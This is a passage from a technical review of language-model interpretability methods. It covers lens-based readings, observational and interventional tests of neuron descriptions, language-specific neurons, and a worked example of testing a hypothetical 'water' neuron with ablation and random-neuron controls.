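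Davide and Collovà conclude that the Jacobian lens helps with reading but not with intervention. The claim about intervention is well supported, since the two lenses' directions worked about equally well. The advantage in reading is less certain. It rests on four prompts and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). In all four, the true name was just inside the top ten for the Jacobian lens and between ranks 17 and 21 for the other lens. The paper gives no false-positive rate for either lens, which matters because the Jacobian lens also showed competing painters for a question about the Mona Lisa. A true name in the top ten may therefore be only one of several candidates.

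The probe's failure shows most clearly that a readable direction needn't affect the output. But the probe was most accurate at layer 10, and the team removed its direction only in layers 19 to 29, so the model might use the information earlier. The probe also detects that a statement is false without identifying the correct name, so its 14 detections aren't directly comparable with those of the lenses.

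The intervention doesn't test the reading of the true name either, because it removes only the false one. Lowering the score of "London" could lead the model to output its next candidate, whether or not the earlier "Paris" reading contributed. If the "Paris" direction is responsible for the corrections, removing both directions at once should prevent them. The benchmark also scores only names that are single tokens in Minerva's vocabulary, which favours well-known names.

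### Tests of neuron descriptions

A neuron's description can be wrong about the texts that activate it, its effect on the output, or both. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The observational test checks whether the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the neuron causally mediates the concept, so that changing its activation changes how the model handles the concept.

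Huang and colleagues applied both to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. GPT-4 based these descriptions on activating texts, not on vocabulary projections, so the result is a warning about plausible labels in general.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). An input-based evaluation checks whether a description predicts what activates a feature, and an output-based evaluation checks whether it predicts the feature's effect on generated text. The usual method, which describes a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, has drawbacks for predicting effects. Combining input-based and output-based descriptions gave the best results on both evaluations.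 The combination sometimes revealed a meaning that neither description contained.

Vocabulary projection of a value vector describes only a neuron's output, not the inputs that activate it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports results for both sides of a 125-million-parameter model. Even though the model was designed to be readable, only 38.7% of its units had output lists that fit a nameable category, while 78% of the MLP's input detectors responded decisively to some inputs and not to others. A unit can therefore respond to something specific without having a readable token list.

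### Neurons that affect one language

Researchers have also searched for language-specific neurons, usually using activations instead of token lists. Tang and colleagues introduced the standard measure, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), which studied Llama-2 and BLOOM. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes how to calculate it. For each neuron, researchers measure the share of tokens in each language on which its activation is positive, scale these shares to add up to 1, and calculate their entropy.

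Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens and 3% each of English and Chinese tokens. Scaled to sum to 1, these rates are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which gives an entropy of 0.53 bits. A neuron equally active in all three languages would have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Tang and colleagues excluded neurons that were rarely active and selected the 1% with the lowest entropy. A selected neuron may still belong to two or more languages.

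This selection shows only that a neuron's activation depends on the language of the input. To test how the neurons affect the output, Tang and colleagues changed their activations and measured how well the model predicted text and which language it wrote in.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 21 languages and newer models. Most of the neurons they found in Llama-3.1-8B were in layers 17 to 28. They found 781 for Hindi, 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan, more than for languages in Latin script. Swedish and Danish shared about three quarters of their neurons.

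The team then asked the model six simple questions in one language and tried to make it answer in another. They switched off the neurons for the input language and added each target-language neuron's average activation to its current value. With the top 5% of neurons, the model answered in the target language in 55.4% of cases. When they replaced activations with fixed values instead, it did so in 42.8%. The method worked better for widely used languages such as Chinese and German.

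These results support the second claim, that changing the neurons changes the output language. They are weaker evidence that the neurons normally determine it, because the intervention adds large activations for a language that the prompt doesn't contain. The main comparison also lacks an equally large set of random neurons. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) does include a baseline set of neurons in its amplification tests. It found the fewest language-specific neurons for English in every model, possibly because English is spread over more general neurons.

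Verma and colleagues tested what such neurons respond to by shuffling the words in each sentence. Many languages kept most of their language-specific units, with overlap often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages in Cyrillic script. This suggests that the units depend more on the tokens than on grammar. Interventions affected text generation most when they targeted units that remained stable under such changes to the text, so language-specific activation alone doesn't identify the neurons that matter most.

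It is unclear whether these neurons' projections would show which language each neuron affects. Gurgurov and colleagues apply the logit lens to the output of each layer, but not to the neurons' value vectors. A Hindi neuron in layer 28 has few layers after it, so it might directly promote Devanagari tokens. But Marathi and Nepali also use Devanagari, so the neuron's top tokens would identify the script but not the language. A Tibetan neuron might promote only byte tokens. And a neuron that promotes the word "Hindi" might, like the "Spanish" direction in Claude, help the model name the language without making it write in Hindi.

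To test this, an analyst could score each neuron by how strongly it promotes Devanagari tokens relative to random neurons from the same layer. If the projection predicts the effect, removing the highest-scoring neurons should reduce Hindi output the most. Repeating the test with Marathi would show whether the effect is specific to Hindi.

### A neuron whose list reads "water, Water, eau"

Suppose an analyst finds a neuron with these three tokens at the top of its list. The neuron could promote the concept of water in any language, or only words for water in Latin script. The French token is also ambiguous, because "eau" ends words like "plateau" and "bureau". Tests with Hindi and Chinese can distinguish these possibilities. The invented model's tokenizer splits the Hindi word for water, पानी (pani), into पा and नी, and encodes the Chinese word, 水, as a single token.

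The analyst first checks the sign of the neuron's activation, since a negative one would promote the other end of the list.

For the input test, the analyst collects fifty sentences about water in each of English, French, Hindi and Chinese, and copies each one with "milk" in place of "water". The analyst should measure the activation from the last piece of the word onward, because the model can't recognize a split word before then. A higher activation for water than for milk in all four languages would show that the neuron detects the concept across scripts. Adding Hindi in Latin letters helps interpret a failure. If "pani" activates the neuron but पानी doesn't, the neuron depends on the script. If neither does, the neuron may respond only to certain languages, or the model may not recognize the romanized word.

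The output test uses prompts that lead to the word without containing it, such as "Fish live in". The analyst ablates the neuron by setting its activation to its average on unrelated text in the same language, because an average from English text could disturb Hindi output for reasons that have nothing to do with water.

The measure is the probability of the whole word, which is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. For example, ablation might leave the probability of पा, which also begins पास ("near"), at 0.30 but reduce the probability of नी after it from 0.90 to 0.30. The probability of पानी would then fall from 0.27 to 0.09, but first-token scoring would show no change. The analyst also has to check that the word ends after its last piece, since 水 also begins 水平 ("level").

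The table shows one possible set of results. The drop is the natural logarithm of the probability before ablation divided by the probability after it.

| Word | Before | After | Drop | Drop for "milk" in that language | Largest drop from 100 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| eau | 0.36 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| पानी | 0.27 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
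| 水 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Here the neuron helps the model write words for water in three scripts, although its top tokens include such words in only one of them. The figures for "milk" come from prompts that lead to that word, and they rule out a general effect on Hindi. If the figure for the Hindi word for milk had fallen as much as the one for पानी, the neuron would probably support Hindi output as a whole.

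The random neurons should come from the same layer and make contributions of similar size on the same prompts. Otherwise most of them would be nearly inactive, and removing them would change little. If the tested neuron were no different from these 100 controls, it would have only about a 1% chance of having a larger effect than all of them. Unlike ROTATE's output test, these measurements don't depend on the projection that produced the list.

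Other combinations of results would lead to different conclusions:

| Hindi and Chinese sentences about water activate the neuron | Ablation lowers पानी and 水 | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The neuron represents water across the three scripts |
| yes | no | It detects water in all of them but promotes only Latin-script words, or other neurons compensate |
| no | yes | It helps to write the words but doesn't respond to reading them |
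| no | no | It is specific to English and French, or to Latin script |

If ablating the neuron had no effect even on "water", the list would have failed its simplest test. Other neurons might still be compensating, so the analyst could remove the neuron together with those that have the most similar value vectors, and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. Increasing the neuron's activation is less informative because it shows only what the neuron can do at that strength.

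If ablation lowers the scores for पानी and 水, the analyst still has to explain why they are missing from the list. 水 has its own token, so it should rank near the top among Chinese tokens if the neuron promotes it directly. If it ranks lower, the neuron's effect on it probably passes through later layers. The analyst can check this by holding the later layers' outputs fixed during the ablation, which leaves only the direct effect.

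For पानी, the tokenizer is the obvious factor to test. An analyst can split the word differently, such as into one token per character, if the model's existing vocabulary allows it. Simply swapping in a new tokenizer wouldn't work, because the model has learned vectors only for its existing tokens. If the neuron still activates on the word after the new split, it doesn't depend on one particular pair of tokens.

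A stronger test uses a second model, trained on the same text with a tokenizer that has a single token for पानी. Neuron numbers don't match between the two models, so the analyst looks for a neuron with a similar pattern of activations on the same sentences, then repeats the ablation. If पानी appears near the top of that neuron's list, the first tokenizer probably kept it off the original list. If पानी doesn't appear but ablation still lowers its probability, its absence is more likely due to a low average score for Devanagari tokens or an effect through later layers. Failing to find a matching neuron would be inconclusive, because the second model might represent the same concept across several neurons.
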